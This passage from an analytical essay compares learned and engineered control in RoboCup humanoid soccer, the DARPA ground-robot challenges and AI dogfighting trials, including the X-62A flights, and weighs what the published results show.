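2. They trained a single network to do both. At first it learned partly by imitating the two earlier policies. Once it played well enough, the imitation stopped. Its opponents were earlier versions of itself, a method called self-play, so they got better as it did.

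The first stage was necessary. Without it, the robot learned either to roll along the ground or to stand upright without scoring.

| Skill on the real robot | Scripted | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
| Ball speed, kick with a run-up | – | 2.77 m/s |

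The learned player walked nearly three times as fast as the scripted one and turned four times as fast, partly by spinning on a corner of its foot. But the scripts were the ones available for the robot, with some extra tuning, and better engineering could have narrowed the gap. Haarnoja and colleagues cite optimised controllers, of the kind that top RoboCup teams used, that walked at 0.45 metres per second and turned at 2.01 radians per second. The learned player walked 27% faster and turned 42% faster than these, but the comparison is rough because the optimised controllers ran only in a simulator, with unrealistically strong motors.

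Self-play also taught the robot some tactics. In all ten trials against a stationary opponent with the ball, the learned player first moved between the ball and its own goal. But it was playing a much simpler game than RoboCup, with no teammates and few rules, and motion-capture cameras supplied the positions of everything on the field. When it had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts on the real robot and 35 of 50 in simulation.

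By 2026, learned movement was normal in competition. B-Human switched from the NAO to two robots made by the Chinese company Booster Robotics, the K1 and the larger T1. It trained its own walking and kicking by extending Booster's open RL software from *Booster Gym* (2025). Röfer and colleagues report walking speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second while playing a ball and kicks of up to 10 metres per second.

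In B-Human's *RL Walking and Kicking*, a learned policy controls the robot's joints during a kick, while other software sets the kick's direction and speed. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the joint angles, the ball's position and velocity, and the desired direction and speed of the kick, and it returns target positions for the joints.

HTWK Robots, a team from the Leipzig University of Applied Sciences, started with the standard walking and demonstration vision systems from Booster, its robot's maker, and planned to replace both with systems it trained itself (Tilgner, Seering and colleagues, 2026, *HTWK Robots*). Engineered walking is also still in use. The *BigHeroX Team Description* (2026), from a Hunan University team new to the humanoid league, describes a robot from another maker that walks using model predictive control (MPC).

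### A learned kick in detail

Tsinghua Hephaestus, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, went further by training one policy to search for the ball, approach it and shoot. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the policy on a Booster T1, a robot about 1.2 metres tall that weighs 30 kilograms. The robot used only its own sensors, without motion capture.

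The reward resembles the gate-progress reward in drone racing. The robot earned points for getting closer to the ball, ten times as many points per metre for moving the ball closer to the goal, and a bonus for scoring. A second network compared the robot's movements with 76 seconds of human walking and 30 seconds of human kicking, and the robot earned more points for moving like a human. Training took about a day on eight graphics processors.

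The main difficulty was that the robot's view of the ball is late and inaccurate. To measure this, the team recorded about an hour of a real robot watching a ball while motion-capture cameras recorded the ball's true position. The typical error grew with distance:

standard deviation of the error = 0.149 + 0.124 × distance to the ball (both in metres)

That error comes to 27 centimetres at 1 metre and 52 centimetres at 3 metres, while the arch of the robot's foot is 23 centimetres long. The camera data also arrived about 116 milliseconds late. The team added these errors and delays to the simulator, much as the Zurich team did for Swift, and gave the policy a one-second memory. In the last second before a kick, the policy's estimate of the ball's position was off by 19 centimetres, compared with 34 centimetres for the raw camera estimate.

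The real robot scored in about 80% to 90% of trials from positions nearer the goal and 60% to 70% from farther back, and it never fell. Each position had ten trials, so nine successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Nobody defended the goal, and the robot could kick again if the ball stayed in play.

Wang and colleagues also compared the policy with the hand-written strategy of a RoboCup runner-up, which steered the robot's built-in walk. Starting 1.5 metres from the ball, the hand-written strategy took about 2 seconds to kick when the robot faced the goal and about 5 when the goal was behind it. The robot had to shuffle around the ball to line up the shot. The learned policy took about 1.5 seconds from every direction because it lined up the shot during the approach and made the kick part of its last step.

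A team at the University of Texas at Austin trained a similar policy for the same model of robot. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (Xu, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored in 79.5% of simulated trials and 10 of 15 real ones. The team first trained a policy that always received the ball's true position, then trained a second policy to imitate it using noisy information. The second policy scored in only 52.3% of simulated trials before further reinforcement learning with the noise included.

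These robots kick fairly gently. According to *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), the strongest reported shooting result for a full-size humanoid is a peak ball speed of 13.1 metres per second, with an average miss of 0.73 metres from 3 metres away.

### Individual decisions

B-Human still uses hand-written rules to decide when a robot should shoot, dribble or get out of the way. The rules are written in a programming language that the team developed itself. A conventional path planner treats obstacles as circles and finds a route around them.

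The clearest attempt to learn these decisions came in 2024 from WisTex United, a joint team of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Texas at Austin. Labiosa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack*, kept B-Human's published software for seeing, walking and kicking, and trained four policies to choose what to do. Hand-written rules switched between them:

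- If an upright teammate was closer to the ball, the robot used the positioning policy.
- If the robot was near the ball in the opponent's goal box, it used the near-goal policy.
- If an opponent was within half a metre of the ball, it used the duelling policy.
- Otherwise, it used the midfield policy.

The team won seven of its eight games, outscoring its opponents 39 to 7, and took the title in the lower division of the Standard Platform League. In tests with real robots against a weakened goalkeeper and defender, the full set of policies scored in six of ten attempts. Removing the midfield policy reduced that to zero, removing the duelling policy to three, and removing the near-goal policy to four.

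The choice of simulator greatly affected how well a policy worked on real robots. Labiosa and colleagues trained one near-goal policy in a crude simulator, where robots were moving rectangles, and another in a detailed one. Against a goalkeeper and a defender, the two policies did about equally well in simulation. On real robots, the one from the detailed simulator scored nine times in ten, and the other scored four times in ten. But training one robot on the full field in the detailed simulator would have taken weeks, so the team used it only for situations near the goal.

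Hand-written switching also let the team adjust how the robots played without retraining. After seeing the near-goal policy do well, the team enlarged the area where it took over. WisTex United beat the same opponent 2–1 in its first game and 8–0 in its last.

### Team play

B-Human's robots exchange short messages and choose a tactic together. Hand-written rules then give each robot a role, such as going for the ball or holding a position. In 2023 the team won the Standard Platform League with fewer than four bytes of messages per robot per second.

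Tsinghua Hephaestus also left team play to hand-written rules in its 2025 matches, although its robots had learned much of the kick. The rules handled free kicks and chose one attacker. Only that robot could use the learned policy, and only when the ball was close and the space in front was clear. The policy had no information about opponents or teammates. In *Tsinghua Hephaestus 2026 Team Description Paper*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) name coordination and the range of skills as the system's main limitations and plan to use learning to improve both.

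UT Austin (2026) reports that its UT Austin Villa team also programmed coordination before the matches. One of its free-kick rules repeatedly called for a pass to a teammate when no teammate was on the field. Such mistakes are easy to make, but people can usually find and fix a faulty rule faster than they can retrain a policy.

Training a whole team is hard because matches are long and one robot's best move depends on what the others do. In early two-against-two experiments, Google DeepMind saw a simple division of labour, in which a robot left the ball alone if its teammate was closer. However, the players moved less nimbly than in the one-against-one game.

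Team play matters most in the Small Size League, where the robots have wheels and overhead cameras track every robot's position. Successful teams there have long relied on engineered planners that compare possible passes and calculate paths around opponents. The German team TIGERs Mannheim won its four group games at the 2025 Japan Open by a combined 32–0, according to RoboCup SSL Japan (2025). In 2026 the RoboCup Small Size League gave TIGERs Mannheim the Excellence Award, which recognises success on the field, sportsmanship and knowledge sharing.

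### The 2026 results in Incheon

RoboCup 2026 took place in Incheon, South Korea. Smith (2026), in *#RoboCup2026*, lists the top three humanoid teams in each division, and Booster Robotics (2026) identifies the winners' robots:

| Division | Winner | Runner-up | Winner's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Invic, Wuhan University | Hamburg Bit-Bots | Booster K1 Air |
| Middle | B-Human | HTWK Robots | Booster K1 |
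| Large | Tsinghua Hephaestus | CAU Mountain&Sea, China Agricultural University | Booster T1 |

B-Human won all eight of its games, by an average of 9.2 goals to 0.4, and beat HTWK Robots 6–0 in the final (DFKI, *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions*, 2026). Tsinghua Hephaestus won its final 6–2 after being tied 1–1 at half-time (Tsinghua University, 2026).

On 5 July, B-Human and HTWK Robots also played the first 11-against-11 match between humanoid robots, which B-Human won 4–0. The RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls it a full match, but DFKI reports that it lasted only one half. DFKI credits B-Human's passing game for the win, which had also been important to its earlier titles.

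Booster counts 38 of the 59 humanoid entrants as users of its robots. Those teams won all three titles and took at least eight of the nine podium places. Because they made up about two-thirds of the entrants, they would win all three titles roughly a quarter of the time even if the robots gave no advantage. In the Middle Division, every team used Booster's K1, so a team using a Booster robot was certain to win.

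### Learned movement or better robots?

HTWK Robots' results suggest that buying a better robot helps a great deal. In 2025 the team entered NAOs in the Standard Platform League and K1 robots, which it had been working with for only about three months, in the kid-size competition. The K1 team won its final 11–0, while the NAO team went out in the quarter-finals, according to HTWK Leipzig (2025). However, the two teams faced different opponents, and no team in the Standard Platform League could gain a hardware advantage because all of them used NAOs.

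The K1 also came with movement software. DFKI reports that every team in the 2026 Middle Division used movements trained with RL, and that many used the ones Booster supplied. Teams that bought the robot therefore got stronger motors and a learned gait together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Some teams also aren't entirely independent of Booster. HTWK's team description has a lead author who lists Booster as his employer, and members of Tsinghua Hephaestus helped write *Booster Gym*.

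B-Human's opponents in Incheon had the same robot, so hardware can't explain its large wins. DFKI says that B-Human's own running, shooting and getting up gave it a "decisive advantage" over teams that used Booster's movements. But DFKI is one of the team's parent institutions, and B-Human was already winning on equal hardware before it switched to RL. It won all ten NAO tournaments that Röfer and colleagues list from 2021 to 2025. Some of its lead in 2026 probably came from the passing, positioning and other software it had built over those years.

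The margins also varied widely between the same two teams. At the German Open in March 2026, B-Human beat HTWK Robots 6–1 in the Middle Division final. In the Large Division, B-Human lost to HTWK Robots once before winning the final 4–1 (DFKI, *New Robots, New League*, 2026). In August, B-Human won two finals against them in Beijing, 9–0 and 13–3 (DFKI, *Double victory in Beijing*, 2026). HTWK Robots had planned to train its own movements that year, so these results may not be a comparison between learned movement and Booster's standard version.

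The timed kicks are better evidence because they test one skill separately from the rest of the team's software. Wang and colleagues' policy was 0.5 to 3.5 seconds faster per kick than hand-written control of the built-in walk. That is enough to matter in a match. UT Austin Villa, which finished fourth of 22 in the Large Division, found that its striker took so long to line up with the goal that defenders often had time to block the shot.

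## What decided the DARPA ground robot challenges?

Between 2004 and 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a series of prize contests in which ground robots crossed deserts, drove in traffic, worked through a mock disaster site and searched underground. DARPA compared how well and how fast the robots handled the terrain. They didn't play directly against each other, unlike soccer teams or the pilots in DARPA's air combat trials.

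Breakdowns and mistakes decided much of the ranking. Learning made the 2005 winner faster and helped the 2021 winner's robots walk, but people engineered most of the winning software.

| Contest | Field | Winner and margin | Human control of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | 15 started, none finished | None | – |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 23 started, 5 finished | Stanley, by minutes | None |
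| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 11 started, 6 finished | Boss, by about 19 minutes | None |
| Robotics Challenge, 2015 | 23 robots, 3 full scores | DRC-HUBO, by 5 min 58 s | Operators chose targets and sometimes steered |
| Subterranean Challenge, 2021 | 8 teams in the final | CERBERUS, on a tiebreak | One supervisor for all its robots |

### The desert races

The first race, in March 2004, was a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got further than about 7 miles (5% of the course). In October 2005, five vehicles finished a course of 132 miles (Orenstein, 2005, *Computerized Car Is Champ*). The fastest was Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford University, which finished in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds.

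*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the Stanford team's car and the race. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically cover the course, so the Stanford team treated the race as a software problem. Two hours before the start, each team received a list of 2,935 coordinates with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. The car therefore didn't have to choose a route, but it had to find the road and avoid obstacles without human help.

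Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough to drive safely at 25 miles per hour. The team thought it would need to reach 35. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so 35 miles per hour takes almost twice as much road. A colour camera could see far enough, but the appearance of safe ground changed with the light, the dust and the road surface. The team solved this by having the lasers teach the camera during the race:

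1. The lasers found a patch of clear ground, typically 10 to 20 metres ahead.
2. The software located that patch in the camera image and used its pixels as examples of safe ground.
3. It grouped their colours into clusters, and recorded each cluster's average colour, spread and number of pixels.
4. If a new cluster resembled a stored one, it merged them. Otherwise it stored the new cluster, and if the memory was full, it dropped the one with the fewest pixels.
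5. It marked other pixels as drivable if their colour was close to a stored cluster and they connected to the original patch.

To merge two clusters, the software took a weighted average:

new average = (m₁ × μ₁ + m₂ × μ₂) ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

Here μ is a cluster's average colour and m is its number of pixels. If a stored cluster has 900 pixels with an average redness of 100, and a new one has 300 pixels with an average of 120, the merged average is 105. The software also reduced every pixel count a little after each picture, so old colours gradually lost influence.

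This method needed no human labels and often extended Stanley's view to 70 metres. At the qualifying event, it adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second. But the software marked the grass as unsafe until the car reached it, even though the grass was drivable. The team therefore used the camera only to set the speed. If the software did not detect 40 metres of clear path ahead, the car slowed to 25 miles per hour and relied on its lasers.

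Thrun and colleagues estimate that without its camera, Stanley would have finished about 11 minutes later, in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, and might have lost first place to Sandstorm, a vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University.

Learning also helped the car detect obstacles with its lasers. An error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt shifts the apparent height of ground 30 metres away by about 26 centimetres, and the software counted a height difference of 15 centimetres as an obstacle. At first it marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked. The team changed the test to allow for tilt errors that grew with the time between two laser readings, then tuned its settings automatically on recordings of a person driving, counting the ground under the car as safe and strips on either side as obstacles. The engineered change and the automatic tuning together cut the share of drivable ground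 marked as blocked to 0.002%.

People designed the planner, which compared possible paths, and the steering rule:

steering angle = angle of the path relative to the car + arctan(k × distance from the path ÷ speed)

The engineers chose k. With k = 1, a car half a metre off its path turns its wheels an extra 5.7 degrees at 5 metres per second but only 2.9 degrees at 10, which avoids violent corrections at high speed.

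Stanley also had to finish without breaking down. In December 2004 it averaged about one mile between failures that required a person to take over. By July 2005 it averaged 20 miles. If failures came at random at that rate, a car would complete 132 miles only about once in 700 attempts. Stanley drove its last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure, but even that record is statistically consistent with a chance of finishing as low as 39%. During the race, Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times, which created phantom obstacles and caused four significant swerves. One swerve took the car onto the bank beside the road, which luckily was drivable.

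### The Urban Challenge

In 2007 the vehicles had to drive 85 kilometres around a disused air base, obeying California's traffic rules among 50 cars with human drivers. Of the 89 teams that registered, 11 reached the final. Six finished, three of them without human intervention.

*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) reports that Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from a team led by Carnegie Mellon, won in 4 hours, 10 minutes and 20 seconds. The driving methods it describes are largely engineered. Like TUM's racing car, Boss generated many possible paths, scored them for obstacles and smoothness, and followed the best. It relied mainly on lasers and radar because the team considered direct measurements of distance and speed more useful than camera images, which are harder to interpret.

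Boss's software also had several layers of rules for getting unstuck. If the lane ahead seemed blocked, the car tried goals further along it, then backed up 10 metres for a different view. At a blocked intersection, it tried another exit. If the car had moved less than a metre in five minutes, a separate program sent it to a random point nearby.

Boss needed these rules in the final. It swerved towards a concrete wall after its software misjudged the direction of an oncoming vehicle, then sat turning its wheels for about a minute until its position estimate shifted by 2 centimetres and the planner found a way out. Later, a bug left it waiting behind a car that had already gone. The recovery rules eventually triggered a U-turn, which added 2.7 kilometres but kept Boss in the race.

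Boss won despite making errors. Urmson and colleagues estimate that human help on three occasions would have saved it about 15 minutes, less than its winning margin. The runner-up, Stanford's Junior, also lost time to a bug that made it repeat part of the course.

The team had driven more than 3,000 kilometres autonomously in testing and kept a list of over 250 situations to retest after software changes. Long test drives also revealed that a 2-millimetre gash in a wire had cut the car's electrical power, a fault no simulation would have found.

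### The Robotics Challenge

Time decided the winner of the DARPA Robotics Challenge because three teams completed all eight tasks, as Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) explains. DARPA designed the challenge after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or rough ground, and climb stairs. KAIST's DRC-HUBO won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. The Florida team IHMC took 50:26 and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue took 55:15, according to The Robot Report.

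DRC-HUBO was a humanoid with motorised wheels on its knees and casters on its feet. The team leader, Jun Ho Oh, said in IEEE Spectrum's *How KAIST DRC-HUBO Won DARPA Robotics Challenge* that "bipedal walking [for robots] is not very stable yet." He considered several ways to avoid falls, and knee wheels were the simplest.

Kneeling helps because it lowers the robot's centre of mass and widens its base. A stationary robot tips over when its centre of mass moves past the edge of its base, which happens at a tilt of

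arctan(distance to the edge of the base ÷ height of the centre of mass)

If a standing robot's centre of mass is 80 centimetres up and 10 centimetres horizontally from the edge of its base, the robot tips over when tilted about 7 degrees. If kneeling changes those figures to 40 and 20 centimetres, it tips at about 27 degrees. As with the wedges in robot combat, a simple change of shape reduces what the controller has to do.

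DRC-HUBO knelt to open the door and turn the valve. It also crossed the rubble on its knees, turning its upper body around so that its feet could push the debris aside. It stood only when it had to, for a high socket in the surprise task and for the stairs. It climbed the stairs backwards with its upper body turned to face them, so its knees didn't block the camera's view of its feet.

The course suited this design because robots could plough through loose debris instead of walking over uneven blocks. Most of the top teams used wheels in some way, according to Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge*. The exception was IHMC, whose two-legged robot finished only six minutes behind DRC-HUBO. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that some wheeled and tracked robots still fell and that DRC-HUBO nearly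 did.

Learning played little part in KAIST's win. The team had prepared neural networks to find objects in the camera image, but wanted perception that would never fail, so human operators picked out the objects instead. Software then worked out the object's exact position, and the robot carried out a programmed movement. In the wall-cutting task, for example, operators marked where to cut and the robot moved the drill on its own, pressing with a steady force of 20 newtons. In the driving task, an operator watched live video and sent steering and pedal commands for about a minute.

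### The Subterranean Challenge

In the 2021 final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, teams sent groups of robots into a course of tunnels, caves and built spaces to find and locate hidden objects within an hour. CERBERUS, an international team, tied with the Australian team CSIRO Data61 at 23 points and won because it had reported its last object earlier. Team members Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues wrote *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

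*CERBERUS* (2022), which covers the earlier rounds, describes legged and flying robots, some of them built to survive collisions. The robots planned their own paths, detected objects automatically and set up communication relays, while an operator gave high-level commands, a much less direct form of control than steering a robot by video.

By the final, the team's four-legged robots walked using a policy trained with reinforcement learning in simulation. The policy combined a map of the ground ahead with readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors, so the robots could keep walking when dust or fog spoiled the map. The team reported that none of these robots fell in the final, whereas robots had often fallen in 2015. Mapping and exploration still relied heavily on engineered software. A rival that used both tracked and legged robots scored as many points, so the result doesn't show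 that learned walking decided the contest.

### Did testing beat cleverness?

A common reading of these contests is that robust, well-tested systems beat clever ones. The winners' choices largely support this, since each team gave up a working capability to remove a possible source of failure. Stanley's radar worked very well in tests, but the team left it out of the race because a software driver kept stalling one of the computers. Boss's team had a program that could estimate the shape of unmapped roads, but switched it off because the course didn't require it. KAIST had people identify objects instead of using its object detectors.

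When Atkeson and colleagues asked the 2015 teams what had gone wrong, all of the top six reported a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, or a reset or long delay. IHMC, MIT and Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, still had software bugs after extensive testing on copies of the course, so testing time alone can't explain who won.

Small differences from the practice conditions caused several of the problems. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. A Japanese robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by 4 centimetres. Practising under more varied conditions might have exposed such problems, but repeating the same test would not have. KAIST had practised outdoors for over a month without safety cables, in strong wind and sunlight, which may have made its robot less sensitive to the conditions on the day.

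Caution also took time. WPI-CMU told its operators not to rush, and its two-legged robot never fell. Its software estimated unexpected forces on the robot and froze it when they grew dangerous, which gave the operator time to step in. But the team's first run ended only about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit. Tartan Rescue hurried, and its robot CHIMP fell, but CHIMP was the only robot that got back up, and it came third.

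Being able to recover therefore seems to have mattered about as much as avoiding mistakes. But this evidence comes from the teams' own accounts, and teams may more readily admit to a bug or an operator's slip than to a poor design. A proper test would also need comparable figures for how much each team practised, including those that failed early.

### Would a learned system win now?

DARPA returned to off-road driving with its RACER programme, in which teams put their own software on vehicles that DARPA supplies. The aim is to drive fast across rough country where there may be no road. Stanley couldn't have done this, because its software couldn't tell tall grass from rocks. RACER teams have typically built hybrids, using trained networks to judge the terrain and engineered planners to choose a path. RACER's field trials don't race learned drivers against engineered ones, so they are stronger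 evidence for learned perception on new terrain than for learned control.

In a repeat of the 2005 race, better perception would probably help more than a better steering policy. Stanley's speed over 68% of the course depended on limits the team had calculated beforehand from DARPA's rules and the sharpness of the turns. A faster learned driver would gain nothing where DARPA's limits applied.

The Urban Challenge would also favour trained perception today. Boss recognised other vehicles only by their movement and location, so it would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. Modern networks can tell the two apart, and driverless taxis that use them now carry passengers in several cities. A similar hybrid of learned and hand-engineered parts would be the clear favourite.

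It is harder to predict whether a learned system would win the Robotics Challenge today. By 2026, learned walking had become normal for soccer robots on flat pitches, and CERBERUS had already used it on rough ground. But DRC-HUBO spent more than half of its winning run on two tasks that needed its hands, cutting the wall (about 11 minutes) and the surprise task of moving a plug to another socket (13 and a half minutes). A learned system would need to do such work much faster, with tools it hadn't practised using. π0.7's work in unfamiliar kitchens makes that plausible, although a kitchen robot doesn't have to keep its balance while cutting through a wall. The most likely winner would combine learned walking and handling with engineered planning and a human supervisor, and a fully learned robot working alone would have a much lower chance.

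## Did learned pilots that won simulated dogfights also work in real aircraft?

Learned agents have flown a real fighter jet in mock dogfights against human pilots, and the safety pilots on board never had to take over. Nobody has published who won those fights. The real flights followed a simulated tournament in 2020. The top three agents in that tournament all used reinforcement learning, and the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. No published flight test compares a learned agent with a rule-based one.

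### The AlphaDogfight Trials

A dogfight is a close-range fight in which each aircraft tries to point its guns at the other. DARPA set up the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI agents could learn the basic manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). The trials prepared for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme meant to increase pilots' trust in combat autonomy.

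Eight teams took part, including Lockheed Martin and Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees. In Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot*, DARPA's programme manager said the agents had gone from barely flying to "true behaviors that looked like dogfighting" by the second of three rounds. The last round ran from 18 to 20 August 2020.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the simulator and Lockheed Martin's entry. Each agent worked the controls of a simulated F-16 50 times a second. The guns fired no bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever it pointed almost straight at it from between 500 and 3,000 feet away:

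damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

A second of accurate aim did 0.8 units of damage at 1,000 feet but only 0.4 at 2,000, so getting close was an advantage. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

The teams fought the organisers' agents on the first day and each other on the second. The top four then played a knockout of 20-fight matches, and Heron beat Lockheed Martin in the final. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, came third.

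The entries ranged from rule-based systems to fully learned ones. Heron and Lockheed Martin used RL, while Aurora combined it with hand-written rules and an expert system, according to Hussain, Gaudio and Guha (2022). The standings are a good result for learning, but it is unclear which of the other five entries were rule-based. The teams also differed in skill and resources, so the standings are much weaker evidence about methods than the drone tests on the Split-S track.

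Heron's agent then fought a pilot with the call sign Banger, who had over 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The agent won all five fights. That result is consistent with a true win rate as low as about 57%, but *AI pilot beats human in clean sweep of virtual F-16 dogfights* (Aitken, 2020) reports that Banger never scored a hit, so the match was probably not close. Lockheed Martin's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the same course.

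### How the runner-up's agent worked

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, had three policies that could each fly a whole fight. A fourth network, the selector, chose among them ten times a second.

| Policy | What its reward encouraged |
|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent and staying there |
| Aggressive shooter | Attacking from any direction, with extra reward for close shots |
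| Conservative shooter | Attacking from any direction, with equal reward for near and far shots |

The control-zone policy's reward included a term for position. Directly behind the opponent, this term was approximately

1 − (angle between the agent's nose and the opponent ÷ 180°)

An agent in that position with its nose 18 degrees off target earned 0.9. An agent directly in front of the opponent earned about −1 whichever way it pointed.

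The agents learned to fly through training, but people chose which skills to train and what counted as good flying. Fighter pilots helped design this reward, and experts watched recorded fights so the team could adjust the rewards for all three policies. The team trained the policies for up to a month, then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week. The agents began with easy scripted opponents and moved on to earlier versions of PHANG-MAN and imitations of rival entries.

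The team tested each version in 300 fights against three benchmark opponents. The first version, with two policies, won 157 and lost 105. The version that entered the final event, with three policies, won 191 and lost 57. The team also made other changes between the two versions, including to the rewards and the length of training, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the third policy.

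PHANG-MAN lost the final partly because of how it had trained. The team had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten so that fights would last longer and the shooting policies would get more practice. It had also left the opponent's remaining health out of the agent's inputs. Pope and colleagues suspect that these choices taught PHANG-MAN to value its next position over an immediate kill. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off, while Heron's agent kept attacking head on. PHANG-MAN scored 7% more shots in the final, but from farther away, so each did less damage.

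The fights were also very sensitive to small errors. When the team ran the same networks on a different type of graphics processor, their outputs changed by about a millionth, which sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team had to round the numbers to get consistent results. A real F-16 differs from a simulated one by far more than this, so fights in the real aircraft could also turn out differently, though not necessarily worse.

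### What favoured the agents?

The simulator gave each agent the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation. To score, an agent had to aim within about one degree, which at 3,000 feet is an error of 52 feet, roughly the length of an F-16. Aiming that precisely would be much harder with noisy sensors. The human pilot had to follow the opponent through a virtual-reality headset, although the organisers added a distance display and a pointer to any opponent out of view.

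A collision in the simulator also had no real consequences. Heron's agent won with head-on shots that fighter pilots don't typically use, according to GTRI (2020), the Georgia Tech institute that entered the sixth-placed agent. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft cross the whole scoring zone in 1.4 seconds and collide 0.3 seconds later if neither turns. Heron's agent had not trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, The Washington Times (2024) reports. An uncrewed fighter could take such risks in a real fight without endangering a pilot of its own, but a collision could still destroy an expensive aircraft.

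Banger had only five fights to adapt, and GTRI points out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality. The agents had practised for months in the simulator used for the contest, but the rules stopped them from learning while competing. A pilot with weeks to study one agent might have found a weakness, as people have in other contests.

Perfect information was probably the agents' biggest advantage, because their aim and timing depended on it. Even so, an unfamiliar headset alone is unlikely to explain how two separately built agents swept their matches against highly trained pilots.

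### The X-62A

In December 2022, ACE teams loaded their agents into the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified for research. The programme's agents had started out in simulation less than three years earlier, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

The agents commanded the F-16's stick, rudder and throttle and left the rest to its conventional flight control computer, as Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*. An F-16 is unstable without this computer, which works out how to move the control surfaces to give the response the pilot requests with the stick. The drone policy that won on the Split-S track had a similar arrangement.

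*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Some of the work added what the simulated fights had lacked. For example, the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Engineers could load new software while the jet waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent in flight. This made development fast, but it also means the 21 flights tested a changing set of agents rather than one finished pilot.

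In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their combined speed. In the simulated trials, guns did the most damage well inside 2,000 feet, and Heron's agent had kept attacking inside 800 feet. The live fights therefore didn't test the close head-on attacks that had worked so well in simulation.

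Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disengage the agent, but they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that a learned agent can fly aggressively near another aircraft without breaking the test's safety rules, but little evidence that the agent fought well. Officials withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE for DARPA, said that the agents "performed well" and that gaps remained between simulated and real tests.

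The agents also kept their biggest advantage from the simulator. Search, an Air Force test pilot, writes that the X-62A's agent received the data it needed from the adversary aircraft instead of finding it with sensors. That could amount to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors might produce megabits every second. The aircraft had not faced a non-cooperative adversary either. Even under these conditions, ACE took years, tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of experts.

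In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet at over 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight showed how much officials trusted the system, but it wasn't a contest with a published score.

Later that year, researchers tested a separate safety layer on the same aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes engineered software that overrides commands that would take the jet past set limits. The software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to exceed the limits. A human pilot flew the tests, so they don't show how the software would work with a learned agent. But they suggest a way to let an agent fly aggressively without relying on its training for safety.

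### Centaur in the Gripen E

Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the German company Helsing flew its Centaur agent three times over the Baltic Sea in a Saab Gripen E fighter. Almost all public information about these flights comes from Helsing and Saab. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur learned by RL and self-play, and that the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration paid for the work.

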